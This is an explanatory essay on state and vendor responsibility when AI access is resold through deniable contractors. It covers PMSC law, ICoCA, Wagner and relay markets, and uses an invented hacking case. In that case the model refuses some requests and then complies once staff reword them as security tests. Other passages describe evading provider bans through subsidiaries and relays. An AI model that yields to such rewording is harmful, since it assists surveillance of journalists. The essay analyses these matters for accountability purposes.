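# State and vendor responsibility for AI capabilities resold through deniable contractors

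## The chain from AI developer to state client

Governments have long paid private firms to do military and intelligence work, from guarding convoys to training troops. They can now buy operations that depend on artificial intelligence in much the same way. A ministry that wants to read a critic's email, or to flood another country's social media before an election, can pay a firm that rents access to a commercial AI model, often through another firm, and delivers the result. The ministry doesn't need its own hackers or its own model. Several companies in several countries may then have contributed to a single act, and each can claim that another's contribution was the decisive one.

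The chain starts with the provider, the company that develops an AI model and sells access to it or publishes its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it). A reseller is any firm that resells access to the provider's model, with or without the provider's permission. An integrator is an authorised firm that builds the model into a larger product, such as a data platform for an army. The contractor is a private firm paid to carry out an operation or service for a state, and the state client is the government body that benefits, whether or not it admits to the arrangement. Many traditional contractors are private military and security companies (PMSCs), which sell military or security services (armed, guarding, training, intelligence or support).

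Responsibility becomes harder to assign along such a chain even when everyone in it is honest. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies to machine learning an older idea, the "problem of many hands": when many people build a system, the visible cause of a harm is often far removed from the decision that led to it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which the downstream firm blames the model and the upstream firm blames how its customer integrated it. The problem is worse when firms don't know the risks. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only once several firms' components work together.

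Responsibility is also hard to assign in openly acknowledged military work. Yilma Makonnen, in Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), considers a firm whose software decides which threats stand out on a commander's screen. If a strike goes wrong, the firm did not fire the weapon, the state that backed the partnership did not choose the target, and the officer acted on information that someone else had assembled. Makonnen concludes that responsibility survives but becomes harder to locate. In a deniable chain, someone arranges the contracts to make it hard to locate.

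### Who did it, whose act it was, and who answers for it

Discussions of hired operations often treat three separate questions as one, although answering one does not settle the others. Technical attribution uses evidence to establish who carried out an operation. Legal attribution determines whether the conduct of a person or firm counts as the conduct of a state. Liability and punishment concern who pays compensation, goes to prison or loses access to markets.

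Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company, which provides the Claude models, traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles, and it found no evidence that any government had directed them. On this evidence, the campaign cannot be attributed to a particular client or state, even though the operator of the websites is known.

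Identifying the client would not settle the legal question either. Under the ICRC's *Montreux Document* (2009), a non-binding restatement of the law on PMSCs in armed conflict, a state is responsible for a company's conduct only if something beyond hiring the company ties that conduct to the state.

Human Rights Watch (2026) investigated Colombian contractors who fought in Sudan alongside the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The full report, *From Bogota To El Fasher*, has separate headings for the liability of the Abu Dhabi company that apparently hired the men, the attribution of that company's acts to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the UAE's responsibility for assisting the RSF. The distinction between attribution and assistance matters because a state can break the law by helping wrongdoers even when nobody can show that their acts are legally attributable to it.

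### What makes a contractor deniable

A deniable contractor is one whose link to the state client is hidden or loose enough for the state to disown its acts. The Sudan case has most of the usual features. An agency in Bogotá recruited the men. According to US allegations reported by The Star (2025), a company in Panama signed contracts and received payments to obscure links within the network. The US Treasury describes a retired Colombian officer and his wife as running the scheme through companies in both countries. Although the recruitment was formally private, Human Rights Watch found that recruits passed through an Emirati military base and another apparent military site, and one man said he had skipped immigration controls on arrival.

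Secrecy, layers of subcontracting and foreign registration are all visible there. Registering abroad is even easier for firms that work through computers. Maurer and Hoffman observe in *The Privatization of Security and the Market for Cyber Tools and Services* (2019) that some of these companies have only a few dozen employees and that their physical location matters little to the work, so regulators struggle to establish whose law applies. Some firms have reportedly looked for a convenient jurisdiction.

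Ordinary commercial work provides another kind of cover. In two of the influence operations that Anthropic describes, a working advertising or marketing business ran the campaign alongside its regular work. Such an agency has innocent reasons to have an AI account and to publish for many clients, and a supplier that checked only its company records would find nothing unusual.

The classic reason for a state to use deniable contractors appears in the US National Security Council's 1948 definition of covert operations, as ones for which the government, if they came to light, "can plausibly disclaim any responsibility". Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, distinguish denial towards other states from denial at home, which lets leaders disown knowledge and blame subordinates. They also argue that the denial doesn't have to convince anyone. The failed Bay of Pigs invasion of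 Cuba in 1961 was an open secret, and President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after it. An operation that everyone suspects and no government acknowledges can still signal resolve while its sponsors avoid constitutional accountability. If they are right, exposure alone will do little to deter some clients.

The lawyer Oluwaseyi Mike Bamigboye, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Mercenaries, Private Security, and the Civilian Cost of Outsourced Coercion*, adds that hiring a firm helps a state manage escalation, because the state can apply pressure while staying below the level that would bring clear legal consequences or stronger retaliation. In exchange, the state gives up some control. Bamigboye places private military and security companies at one end of a range, with more oversight and less deniability, and mercenaries at the other, where governments accept weaker control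 because disavowal is easier. Russia kept the model of the Wagner Group, its best-known private force, despite mixed results in the field. Weaker control also helps a state in court, since the tests for legal attribution depend largely on how much the state controlled.

Some clients buy AI-enabled work because they could not build the capability themselves. Anthropic notes that hired influence operations serve these clients, in addition to giving buyers deniability.

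### Security company or arms maker?

There is already some legal experience with companies that provide security and training to states, and rather more with companies that make weapons. *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (Mouratidi, July 2026) compares military AI suppliers with both and finds similarities to each.

An AI developer resembles a private military and security company (PMSC) in that it provides a continuing service. A machine-learning system performs worse as conditions in a conflict change, so somebody has to monitor it, gather feedback from its users and retrain it. Some states would like to take over all maintenance after the sale but concede that they lack the expertise. Company engineers therefore end up working inside military organisations, as some 250 IBM employees reportedly did in Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War. As with PMSCs, no treaty directly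 binds AI developers, and the existing voluntary commitments rest on the duties of the client states.

An AI developer resembles an arms maker in that its engineers make the important choices, about training data, software architecture and interface, long before anybody uses the system, perhaps in peacetime. The law regulates weapons through export licences and legal reviews of new weapons before use. Both apply to military AI in principle, but Mouratidi argues that export control fits badly in practice, because an AI system consists of algorithms, data and models from a network of civilian and military sources in more than one country.

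Lubin (2025), in *AI Broke the Code*, shows that the International Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for private security firms, fits services but not products. The code largely assumes armed people on the spot. Under it, a company should take reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using its goods and services for violations. Lubin objects that with AI "harms can be hardwired before a product ever ships", so he wants duties at the design stage. Stamp (2024), in *Corporate data enablers*, likewise finds minimal accountability under international law for technology companies that supply militaries with data and analytical software.

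Specialists disagree about how close such a supplier is to the eventual attack. Mouratidi cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to international law in cyber operations, whose experts could not agree whether someone who supplies malware takes a direct part in hostilities when attacks are certain to follow but the supplier does not know the target. A provider of a general-purpose model usually knows less than that malware supplier.

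Mouratidi writes about companies that sell to armies more or less openly. For a hired break-in, two further features of software matter at least as much. The first is that it is easy to copy. A PMSC has to recruit and equip each new team, whereas anyone with a model's published weights can copy the file for next to nothing, though running it still costs money. A firm that rents a hosted model can pass on its access by sharing a key. Anthropic reports that one extortion crew worked for about three weeks with an AI access key stolen from a victim. Maurer and Hoffman similarly note that less skilled attackers have taken apart and adapted cyber weapons after states used them.

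The other feature is distance. As Maurer and Hoffman put it, a private actor can be on the front line of a conflict without leaving home. The Colombians had to travel to Sudan, and the videos they posted on the way let Human Rights Watch place them at Emirati bases. A remote operation requires no such journey and may involve very few people. According to Anthropic, a single consultant used Claude to build an interception platform for Mali's state intelligence service, and the platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. That case also shows a limit to the comparison with PMSCs, because the consultant bought a service from Anthropic but delivered something closer to a weapon. The platform ran on local machines with a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account and ended the engineering help.

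Maurer and Hoffman hold that cyberspace amplifies the old problems of private security but does not fundamentally change them. The Stimson Center's *Private Actors, State Responsibility* (2024) recommends the instruments for governing private military and security companies (PMSCs) as a model for governing private actors online. The comparison is persuasive for foreign registration and weak oversight, which PMSC regulators know well, but less so for the copying of AI capabilities, which none of them has had to face.

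### A worked case

The following case is invented. The interior ministry of State A wants to know who is talking to twelve journalists who fled the country and now publish from State E. States A and E are at peace. The ministry hires a contractor registered and managed in State B, a firm of thirty people founded by retired officers of State A's security service. About half of the firm's income comes from ordinary corporate clients. The contractor rents access to an AI model from a reseller in State C, which buys that access from the provider in State D. The contractor connects the model to its own tools, so there is no integrator.

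The contractor's staff use the model to research the journalists, to write messages that trick them into giving up their passwords, and to sort the stolen mail. The model refuses some requests but complies after the staff reword them as security tests. Over five months they break into nine of the twelve journalists' accounts without entering State E. In the fourth month, State A arrests two people whose names appear in the mail.

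| Party | What it knows | Contract terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry (State A) | An official gave the contractor the twelve names and asked for their sources. The ministry did not choose the methods or supervise the work. It received weekly extracts from private messages and kept paying. | The contract is for "media risk monitoring" and has no clause on intrusion. The contractor must obey the law and may not name its client. |
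| Contractor (State B) | It knows the client, the targets and the methods. | It promised the reseller that it would not use the model for hacking or covert surveillance, or share its access. |
| Reseller (State C) | It has the contractor's name, company registration and payment details, and never asked whom the contractor works for. In the second month the provider warned it of suspicious requests. It accepted the contractor's unsupported reply that these were authorised tests. | The provider has authorised it to resell. A flow-down clause obliges it to impose the provider's usage rules on its own customers, and it must check their identity. It may close accounts for breach. |
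| Provider (State D) | It can read the requests and the model's answers, and it sees a customer number. It does not know the contractor's name or that a ministry is involved. Its monitoring flagged the account in the second month. | Its usage rules forbid hacking and covert surveillance. It may demand a customer's name, audit the reseller and suspend access. It used none of these powers until a journalist complained in the fifth month, when it suspended the account. |
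| Journalists (State E) | They have the deceptive messages and a warning from their email company. They do not know who broke in. | They have no contract with anyone in the chain. |

The ministry can say that it paid for monitoring and left the methods to professionals. The reseller can say that it sold a general-purpose tool to a registered company, and the provider can say that it never dealt with that company. These statements are accurate but incomplete. The evidence is also split between different records. The written contract connects the ministry to the contractor but does not mention a break-in. Preparation for the break-in appears in the provider's logs, which contain no reference to the ministry.

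In the ICRC text's terms, State A would be the contracting state and State B the home state. State E is harder to classify, because a "territorial" state is one on whose territory a company operates, and the contractor's staff worked from State B.

Two changes to the facts would alter the chain considerably. First, the reseller could have had no permission and run a relay. This is a server that pools accounts with a provider and passes on requests from users the provider cannot see. There would then be no flow-down clause, and the provider could examine only the relay's own accounts. Second, the contractor could have downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it on its own computers. It would then have needed no reseller, and no one outside the contractor would have a log of its requests.

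## How private military companies are regulated, and where the rules failed

States began writing treaties about hired fighters in the 1970s. The early rules target individual mercenaries, either by removing their legal protection or by making them criminals. Later rules assume that governments will hire companies, and try to make both the companies and their clients behave better. The drafters of these rules were not thinking of stolen email, but they faced the same arrangement as in the worked case, in which a government buys an operation from a firm and may want to disown it. There are now almost fifty years of experience with how such rules work in practice.

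### The mercenary definition

Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war. A captor can therefore try a mercenary merely for having fought. The ICRC's *A. Art. 47 of Protocol I* gives the full definition of a mercenary, which has six conditions that a person must meet in full.

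| A mercenary must | Who falls outside |
| --- | --- |
| be specially recruited, locally or abroad, to fight in an armed conflict | Anyone hired as a guard, trainer or technician |
| take a direct part in the hostilities | Most support staff |
| act essentially for private gain, on a promise (by or for a party to the conflict) of pay substantially above that of its own soldiers of similar rank | Anyone who can plausibly claim another motive, or whose pay is ordinary |
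| be neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory a party controls | Employees who share a nationality with either side |
| not belong to the armed forces of a party | Foreigners who enlist |
| not be on official duty as a member of the armed forces of a state outside the conflict | Military advisers on loan |

An employee who fails to meet any one criterion on this list falls outside the definition, and employees usually fail several. The historian Geoffrey Best, quoted in Völkerrechtsblog, also thought the definition was very easy to escape. At the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US government employed more than 260,000 contractors, according to Dickinson in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*. Their work ranged from building bases and guarding diplomats to cutting soldiers' hair, and few had signed up to fight. Global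 Challenges' *The Privatisation of War* (2019) points out that nationality alone excludes the American, British, Canadian and Australian contractors in those wars, because their countries were parties to the conflicts.

Even when a man fits the Article 47 definition of a mercenary exactly, the consequences are limited. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the definition applies only in international armed conflict, and that a competent tribunal of the power holding the prisoner decides whether he meets it. The question therefore arises only after his capture, and the answer affects only him. Article 47 places no duty on the company that sent him or the government that paid.

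The 1989 UN convention on mercenaries goes further by making it an offence to recruit, use, finance or train them. States that join promise not to do these things either, and must establish jurisdiction over the offences when they are committed on their territory or by their nationals. The definition of a mercenary is also slightly wider. It can include someone who has not yet fought, and a separate peacetime version covers foreigners recruited for a concerted act of violence against a state's government, constitutional order or territory. For wartime, though, the convention keeps the tests of motive, pay, nationality and military status, so most of the loopholes remain. It took nearly twelve years to enter into force, and only 32 states had joined by the start of 2010.

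Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries for 16 years, described these failures in his last report, from December 2003, which the ICRC reprints in part. Recruits could change nationality to hide that they were mercenaries. Most states had not made mercenary activity a crime at home, and in the murder trials of mercenaries that he knew of, the courts had never treated their status even as an aggravating circumstance. He wanted a definition that covered anyone with military training who sells professional services for a criminal purpose, along with the people who recruit, finance and plan. A state that hired such people to avoid acting directly would be no less responsible. States have not adopted his proposal in a treaty.

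Neither existing definition covers the contractor in the worked case. States A and E are at peace, and breaking into an email account is not an act of violence. Even if the two states were at war, the nationality condition would exclude the firm's founders if they are nationals of State A, as they probably are, being retired officers of its security service.

### The Montreux Document

By the 2000s governments were hiring security companies so widely that a ban on mercenaries seemed irrelevant. Switzerland and the ICRC began talks in 2006, and in September 2008 seventeen states, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, agreed on the Montreux Document. It contains 27 statements of existing law and 73 good practices, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*. Sixty-one states and three international organisations now support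 the document.

The Montreux Document's most useful idea is to divide responsibility among governments by their relation to the company. The contracting state hires the company, the territorial state is where it operates, and the home state is the state of its nationality. If a company is registered in one country but managed from another, the home state is the one it is managed from, so on this reading a company cannot choose its regulator by buying a shell company in another country.

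Much of the legal part of the ICRC text repeats the same duties for each kind of state. Each state must do what it can to ensure that the companies within its reach respect humanitarian law, and must not encourage or assist violations. It must also have criminal penalties for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and search for suspects. Contracting states have some extra duties. They may not outsource tasks that the law reserves for officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp, and they owe reparation for a company's violations that are legally attributable to them. A company director or government official may also be liable for crimes by staff under his effective authority if he failed to control them, though a contract alone doesn't make him liable.

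The good practices are more concrete, and many would seem sensible in a contract for AI services. Before hiring, a government should find out who owns the company, what it has done before and how it relates to its subcontractors and subsidiaries. It should avoid choosing on price alone and check that the company could pay for the harm it might cause. The company should have to show that its subcontractors meet equivalent standards, and should be liable for their conduct as far as the law allows. Governments should publish general information about contracts, with secrets removed if necessary, and report to parliament. Home and territorial states should license companies through a central authority with enough trained staff. Suggested enforcement measures include contract penalties, exclusion from future contracts and corporate criminal liability.

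The participating states wrote that no state has a legal obligation to follow any particular good practice, and no court or inspectorate enforces the text. A forum set up in 2014 lets participants exchange experience and links their national supervisors. The document did refute the argument that contractors worked in a legal vacuum. A government that disowns a firm's conduct now has to argue about how existing law applies, which is a weaker position than arguing that no law applies.

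The Montreux Document would still leave large gaps in the worked case. It concerns armed conflict, although it says its good practices might also be useful elsewhere. Humanitarian law doesn't apply here, and although State A and State B still have human rights obligations, these require them to prevent, investigate and remedy a company's misconduct only "in specific circumstances". States C and D, home to the reseller and the provider, fall into the category of "all other states" because neither firm sells military or security services. The advice to contracting states assumes that the client wants a law-abiding contractor. The ministry in State A could have asked how a media-monitoring firm was getting extracts from private messages, but it didn't, and the Montreux Document gives no one else the power to ask on its behalf.

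### The Code of Conduct and its Association

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers turned similar standards into promises by the companies. It opened for signature in November 2010, three years after guards from the American firm Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. It covers the use of force, detention, incident reporting and grievance procedures. Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues (2013) counted 708 signatories by September 2013 in *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*. Signing committed a company to little at that stage. The text, reproduced by the ICRC, obliged signatories to work with states and clients on measurable standards within 18 months. The body that would oversee signatories, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), did not hold its launch conference until September 2013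 (ICoCA, 2013).

ICoCA is a Swiss association with a twelve-seat board divided equally among governments, companies and civil society groups. It certifies companies' policies and management systems, monitors their operations, and handles complaints that a member has broken the Code. Companies can join at a lower level and work up to certification.

ICoCA's records show that its membership has grown in recent years. Its annual report counted 177 companies, 85 of them certified, after growth of nearly 18 per cent a year since 2022 (ICoCA, 2025). By April 2026, it had 189 companies and ten governments, up from three governments in 2017, according to its board minutes (ICoCA, 2026). *Symposium on PMSCs*, Lubin's 2025 essay for the law blog Opinio Juris, described "a significant decline" in participating states and companies. Lubin left that sentence out of the version on ICoCA's own blog, and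 the recent figures support the omission. The earlier total of 708 counts signatures on a declaration, while the 189 companies pay fees and submit to oversight, so the difference between the totals is not evidence of a collapse. A fairer criticism is that most of the firms that were willing to sign never accepted supervision.

ICoCA has few resources to supervise its members, which work in 107 countries and sea areas. In 2024 it had no more than ten full-time staff and spent about two million Swiss francs, 265,540 more than it took in, which halved its reserves. About 39 per cent of its revenue came from fees paid by the companies it oversees. In 2025 ICoCA received nine complaints about security companies, had seven active compliance concerns and expelled no members. With so small a staff in Geneva, it is poorly placed to find out whether there were no expulsions because members behave well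 or because it rarely learns of misconduct.

In April 2024 UN human rights experts wrote about alleged abuses at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where an ICoCA-certified company held the security contract. That December ICoCA sent a team there for its first field-based review. The team interviewed guards, managers, police and local residents, and found no credible evidence against the company. ICoCA's remit did not cover the public police at the mine, so the review did not establish who, if anyone, had committed the abuses. In 2025 ICoCA accepted nine complaints and rejected nine others because they concerned organisations that were not private security companies. If the journalists in the worked case complained about the reseller or the provider, ICoCA would presumably reject the complaint for the same reason. They could complain about the contractor only if it had joined ICoCA and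 they knew who it was.

ICoCA cannot compel anyone to produce documents, and its findings in a dispute do not bind the parties. Its main sanction is expulsion, which, as Lubin observes, hurts a company only if governments require bidders to be members. Where buyers don't require membership, a company can ignore the Code or leave it when it becomes inconvenient.

Some buyers require membership or certification, and this is the best argument for the scheme. ICoCA's staff told a board member that membership was spreading largely because of tendering requirements, above all in Iraq and Somalia. Swiss embassies write certification into their security contracts, and in Uganda every security company on the East African crude oil pipeline must belong. Companies in Uganda are also moving towards certification because they expect it to become mandatory, while some affiliates elsewhere stay at the lower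 level for lack of market demand. These are ICoCA's own accounts of its success, so they deserve some caution, but they are consistent with each other. Firms accept more scrutiny when they would otherwise lose work. Britain, by contrast, only encouraged companies to take part when the Association began. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers Association Launch* reports that the British government "strongly encourages" companies working in complex environments abroad to seek certification and join.

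One can learn little about deniable contractors from the same mechanism. ICoCA's staff estimate that clients drive about 90 per cent of market demand. That helps when the client cares about standards, as a Swiss embassy might. A ministry that wants a firm it can disown will pick one without a certificate, or use a certified firm that passes the work to a smaller company outside the scheme. ICoCA lists oversight of such subcontracting among its priorities, which suggests that it regards the problem as unsolved.

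### The UN draft

A treaty could in principle bind the unwilling as well, or at least the states that joined it. In May 2011, a first UN intergovernmental group already had a draft to consider, the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries' *Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies* (2011). The intergovernmental group's mandate expressly included the option of a legally binding instrument. Six sessions later, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2017) still described the group's task as considering the possibility of a framework. The Council replaced it that year with a group that would work out "the content" of a framework, a mandate that ICoCA (2025) describes as covering both human rights protection and accountability.

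Drafts have come steadily since. The new group discussed a revised fourth draft in April 2025, and Mosidze (2025) analysed a fifth that December in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*. The seventh session took up a revision of the fifth draft, according to Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*. Fifteen years after the first draft convention, the text was still a non-binding draft. On 27 April 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still urging the group to produce an effective international framework, in a speech reposted by Isenberg (2026) in *High Commissioner Türk*. The Council's last extension before the speech gave the group until October 2026, according to the Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework regulating the activities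 of private military and security companies* (2025).

Lubin reports that the March 2025 draft forbids states to contract out combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier drafts had a longer list of "inherently state functions", which also included intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge. Under that list, State A's contract would have been unlawful from the day the ministry signed it, whatever methods the contractor used and whatever the ministry knew about them. Now someone would have to prove the break-ins and connect them to the ministry. Banning the outsourcing of a function avoids much of the argument about whether the state controlled the contractor. But it would also disrupt the many governments that buy intelligence services openly, which may be why the list was shortened.

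Privacy International has asked the group to include the right to privacy throughout the text, because PMSCs increasingly use surveillance technology. The legal affairs committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has approved a draft resolution with minimum requirements for states that license or hire PMSCs. The committee observed that states sometimes use these companies deliberately to conceal their involvement in a conflict. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers agreed that a regional framework, which does not yet exist, could complement the UN's work.

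### Wagner

For most of its existence, the Wagner Group was the kind of company these rules should have caught. It fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic and Mali, and Russia disowned it. In January 2020, when a journalist asked about Russian fighters in Libya, President Vladimir Putin said that any Russians there did not represent the state and received no money from it. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who ran Wagner, denied any connection with it until September 2022. In June 2023 Wagner's men mutinied and marched towards Moscow. Three days after the mutiny collapsed, Putin told a gathering of soldiers that the state had fully financed the group, and that pay and bonuses for the year to May 2023 came to about 86 billion roubles, then roughly a billion dollars. A few weeks later he told the newspaper Kommersant that Wagner did not legally exist, because Russia had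 no law on private military organisations.

Article 47 did not apply to most of Wagner's fighters in Ukraine because they were nationals of a party to the war. It also does not cover internal conflicts, so it did not apply in Mali and the Central African Republic, where Wagner fought for governments against rebels. The fighters come closer to the definition of a mercenary in the 1989 convention. Russia's denials removed one of their defences, since they could hardly claim to be on official duty for a state that denied sending them. But jurisdiction under the convention lies with the state where the offence happens and the state whose nationals commit it, which for Wagner in Africa meant mainly Russia and the governments that had hired it.

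The voluntary schemes had even less effect on Wagner. Russia did not help draw up the Montreux Document and is not one of ICoCA's ten government members. Wagner never joined ICoCA, so ICoCA could not expel it. Only clients could have made the code a condition of their tenders, and clients such as the government of Mali wanted Wagner for combat and had no reason to insist on a code that restricts it.

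Vladimir Putin's own admission finally established that the Russian state had paid for Wagner. He had previously denied it, and he acknowledged it after the group's 2023 mutiny, when it suited him to portray the mutineers as ungrateful employees of the state. By then Wagner had been fighting for nine years, and its funding had not been disclosed through any register or complaints procedure. The admission is strong evidence of financing, but financing alone does not settle whether Wagner's conduct is legally attributable to Russia.

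The mutiny did not end the arrangement either. Bamigboye, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, notes that successor formations including Africa Corps still operate across the Sahel. He argues that regulators should stop sorting actors into mercenaries, contractors and PMSCs and should regulate functions instead. Intelligence support, drone operations, cyber activities and data-driven targeting would attract extra scrutiny whatever the firm calls itself, and governments would have to map responsibility across contractors, subcontractors and "enabling services". This would be a clear improvement for a chain like the one in the worked case, because a contract for "media risk monitoring" would no longer disguise the work, and an AI reseller might well count as an enabling service. But it would not solve the problem Wagner poses. A better definition helps a regulator that is trying to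 investigate, but Russia, which had the most power to investigate Wagner, was its client and already knew what it did.

### Extending the Code to AI

Lubin thinks the Code is worth keeping and wants to adapt it to AI. He finds that it pictures contractors as armed people on the ground, but that picture was already incomplete when companies signed the Code in 2010. Dickinson writes that one 24-hour patrol by an American Predator or Reaper drone could take up to 350 people, including many contractors who maintained the aircraft, helped with take-off and landing, and watched the video. The Air Force has said that contractors do not choose targets, but according to a 2013 *Washington Post* report that she cites, a contractor watching live footage essentially directed a Navy commando to a target. Dickinson concludes that outsourcing and automation together break up decisions about force so thoroughly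 that accountability becomes much harder.

Lubin would first redefine the Code's "security services" by their effects, and suggests that a 2020 US State Department guide to products with surveillance capabilities could serve as a starting point. The current definition already covers "operational and logistical support for armed or security forces", including intelligence and surveillance, so it arguably includes parts of a company such as Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and the software that links their sensors. Cloud platforms, satellite operators and data centres mostly fall outside it.

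He finds unexpected support in the Code's existing text for the design-stage duties he wants to add. Article 25 forbids members to supply goods and services "derived from" violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If a company trained a model on unlawfully gathered data, the Code might already require it to give up the model, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In the worked case, this would matter if the contractor had trained a system on the stolen mail.

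Lubin's last proposal concerns digital rights in wartime. The Code bars companies from contributing to violations, but the law of armed conflict mostly does not address data protection, and lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software is a weapon that needs legal review. Human rights law protects privacy, subject to national security exceptions. He wants the Code to spell out what the rule requires, because companies can hardly comply while that is unsettled.

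ICoCA has shown some interest in this. Its strategic plan to 2030 includes standards for new technology, it has published a toolkit on the subject with the foundation ICT4Peace, and it wants to talk to technology producers as well as security firms. Graduate students working with ICoCA went further, recommending that the Code cover AI and that the definition of a security provider include technology companies that test military products in conflict zones. As of November 2025, though, ICoCA had promised only to "continue consideration of a Code revision".

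The first objection is that ICoCA has neither the staff to check a design duty nor the power to demand the evidence. An assessor certifying a security company examines its policies and management systems, and may visit a site and talk to the guards. To check a design duty, the assessor would also need to obtain and understand training data, test results and perhaps the model itself. A certificate issued without that evidence could do harm, because a government buyer might treat it as a reason to ask no further questions.

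A definition by effects could cover almost any general-purpose product, since even the email provider in the worked case and the company that hosts the contractor's website can affect security. If the Code covered them all, it would lose its focus on firms that chose this line of work. Covering only firms that know how customers use their products would give resellers a reason not to ask. Buyers may also have less leverage over an AI provider with customers in every industry, which might lose only a few government contracts by staying out, with little effect on its business. A guarding company in Iraq, by contrast, may depend on a handful of embassies and oil firms that can insist on membership. An integrator that sells mainly to armies is much more like the guarding company, so making membership a condition of tenders would probably work.

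Lubin is unsure how far such regulation should go. He ends by asking whether states should outsource some of these functions at all, a question the UN drafters partly dropped when they shortened their list of prohibited activities. The UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries has since taken up the role of technology in the industry. Privacy International responded to its call for evidence with *PI's submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries*, for a report due to go to the Human Rights Council in September 2026.

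## How access to AI models is resold

Rules about hired firms are of little use unless someone can identify which firm did the work and for whom. When the work relies on an AI model, this depends largely on how the contractor got access to the model. In the worked case, the contractor bought access from an authorised reseller. It could also have bought access through a subsidiary in a country the provider serves, paid an unauthorised relay, or downloaded an open-weight model without buying access.

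| Route | What the provider sees | What the reseller sees | What the state client sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised resale | The reseller's account, perhaps a customer number, and the requests if the arrangement lets it read them | The customer's name, payments and volume of use | The contractor's results, plus contracts and usage records if it asks |
| Foreign subsidiary | A company with a local address, and its requests; the owner only if it looks | Nothing, unless the subsidiary buys through a cloud | Everything if it owns the parent company; otherwise what the contractor reports |
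| Relay | Pooled accounts, with many people's requests mixed together | Every request and answer, and a payment, but often no real name | Results, with no sure way to tell which model produced them |
| Open-weight model | Nothing after the download | There is no reseller | Results; it could also run the model itself |

### Clouds and subsidiaries

Most resale is authorised. A cloud company offers a provider's model alongside its other services, signs the contract and bills the customer. Aggregators such as OpenRouter give developers one account for many providers' models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes them as charging standard rates under transparent agreements. An integrator such as Palantir, whose products include Claude, adds another layer between provider and user. The provider then relies on these firms to know who the customers are. When Anthropic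 barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, James noted in *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* that it had not yet explained how it would enforce the rule through global cloud resellers.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies had got around the ban. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, a summary of the report, the payments company Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts, accessed through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, let engineers expense personal subscriptions. Other companies used Microsoft's Azure cloud through foreign subsidiaries, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

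These accounts all repeat one newspaper's report, which relied on unnamed sources, so their agreement does not corroborate it. The report is still plausible, because Anthropic had said ten months earlier that some groups kept their access through subsidiaries incorporated abroad, according to RTÉ.

A provider may not know who owns a corporate customer or who employs an individual subscriber. Ant would have looked to Anthropic like a corporate customer in Singapore because it used a subsidiary there, and ByteDance's engineers would have looked like private subscribers because they bought access themselves and claimed it as an expense. Anthropic says it is the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms wherever they are incorporated. If that is right, a subsidiary would not need to hide its Chinese ownership from any other provider.

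Anthropic justified its rule partly by the risk that foreign subsidiaries would use its technology to further military applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). The July reports instead describe programmers who wanted a good coding tool. A subsidiary is also a poor choice for a client that wants to disown an operation. If the ministry in State A owned a company in State C, an investigator might be able to use the company register to trace the company back to the ministry.

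### The relay market

Most of the known trade in relay access serves China, where Anthropic and OpenAI ban the use of their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman 2026) reports that sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in the business.

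Qian's study, published in May 2026, draws on public discussions and informal conversations with people in the market. Sellers usually charged one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens (the units of text providers bill by), and some charged as little as 5 or 10 per cent of the official price. Relays can charge so little because they share flat-rate subscriptions among many users and exploit discounts and promotional credit. Some of the accounts are obtained with stolen payment cards, though Qian could not tell how many.

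Account merchants sell to relay operators, who sell to developers, companies and smaller resellers, who repackage the access for their own customers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal with each other directly. When a provider shuts down one operator, the account merchants and customers remain, and Qian writes that a new proxy can be running within hours. One operator told China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan is enough to open a relay (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026). He had served dozens of people in a day from a single account.

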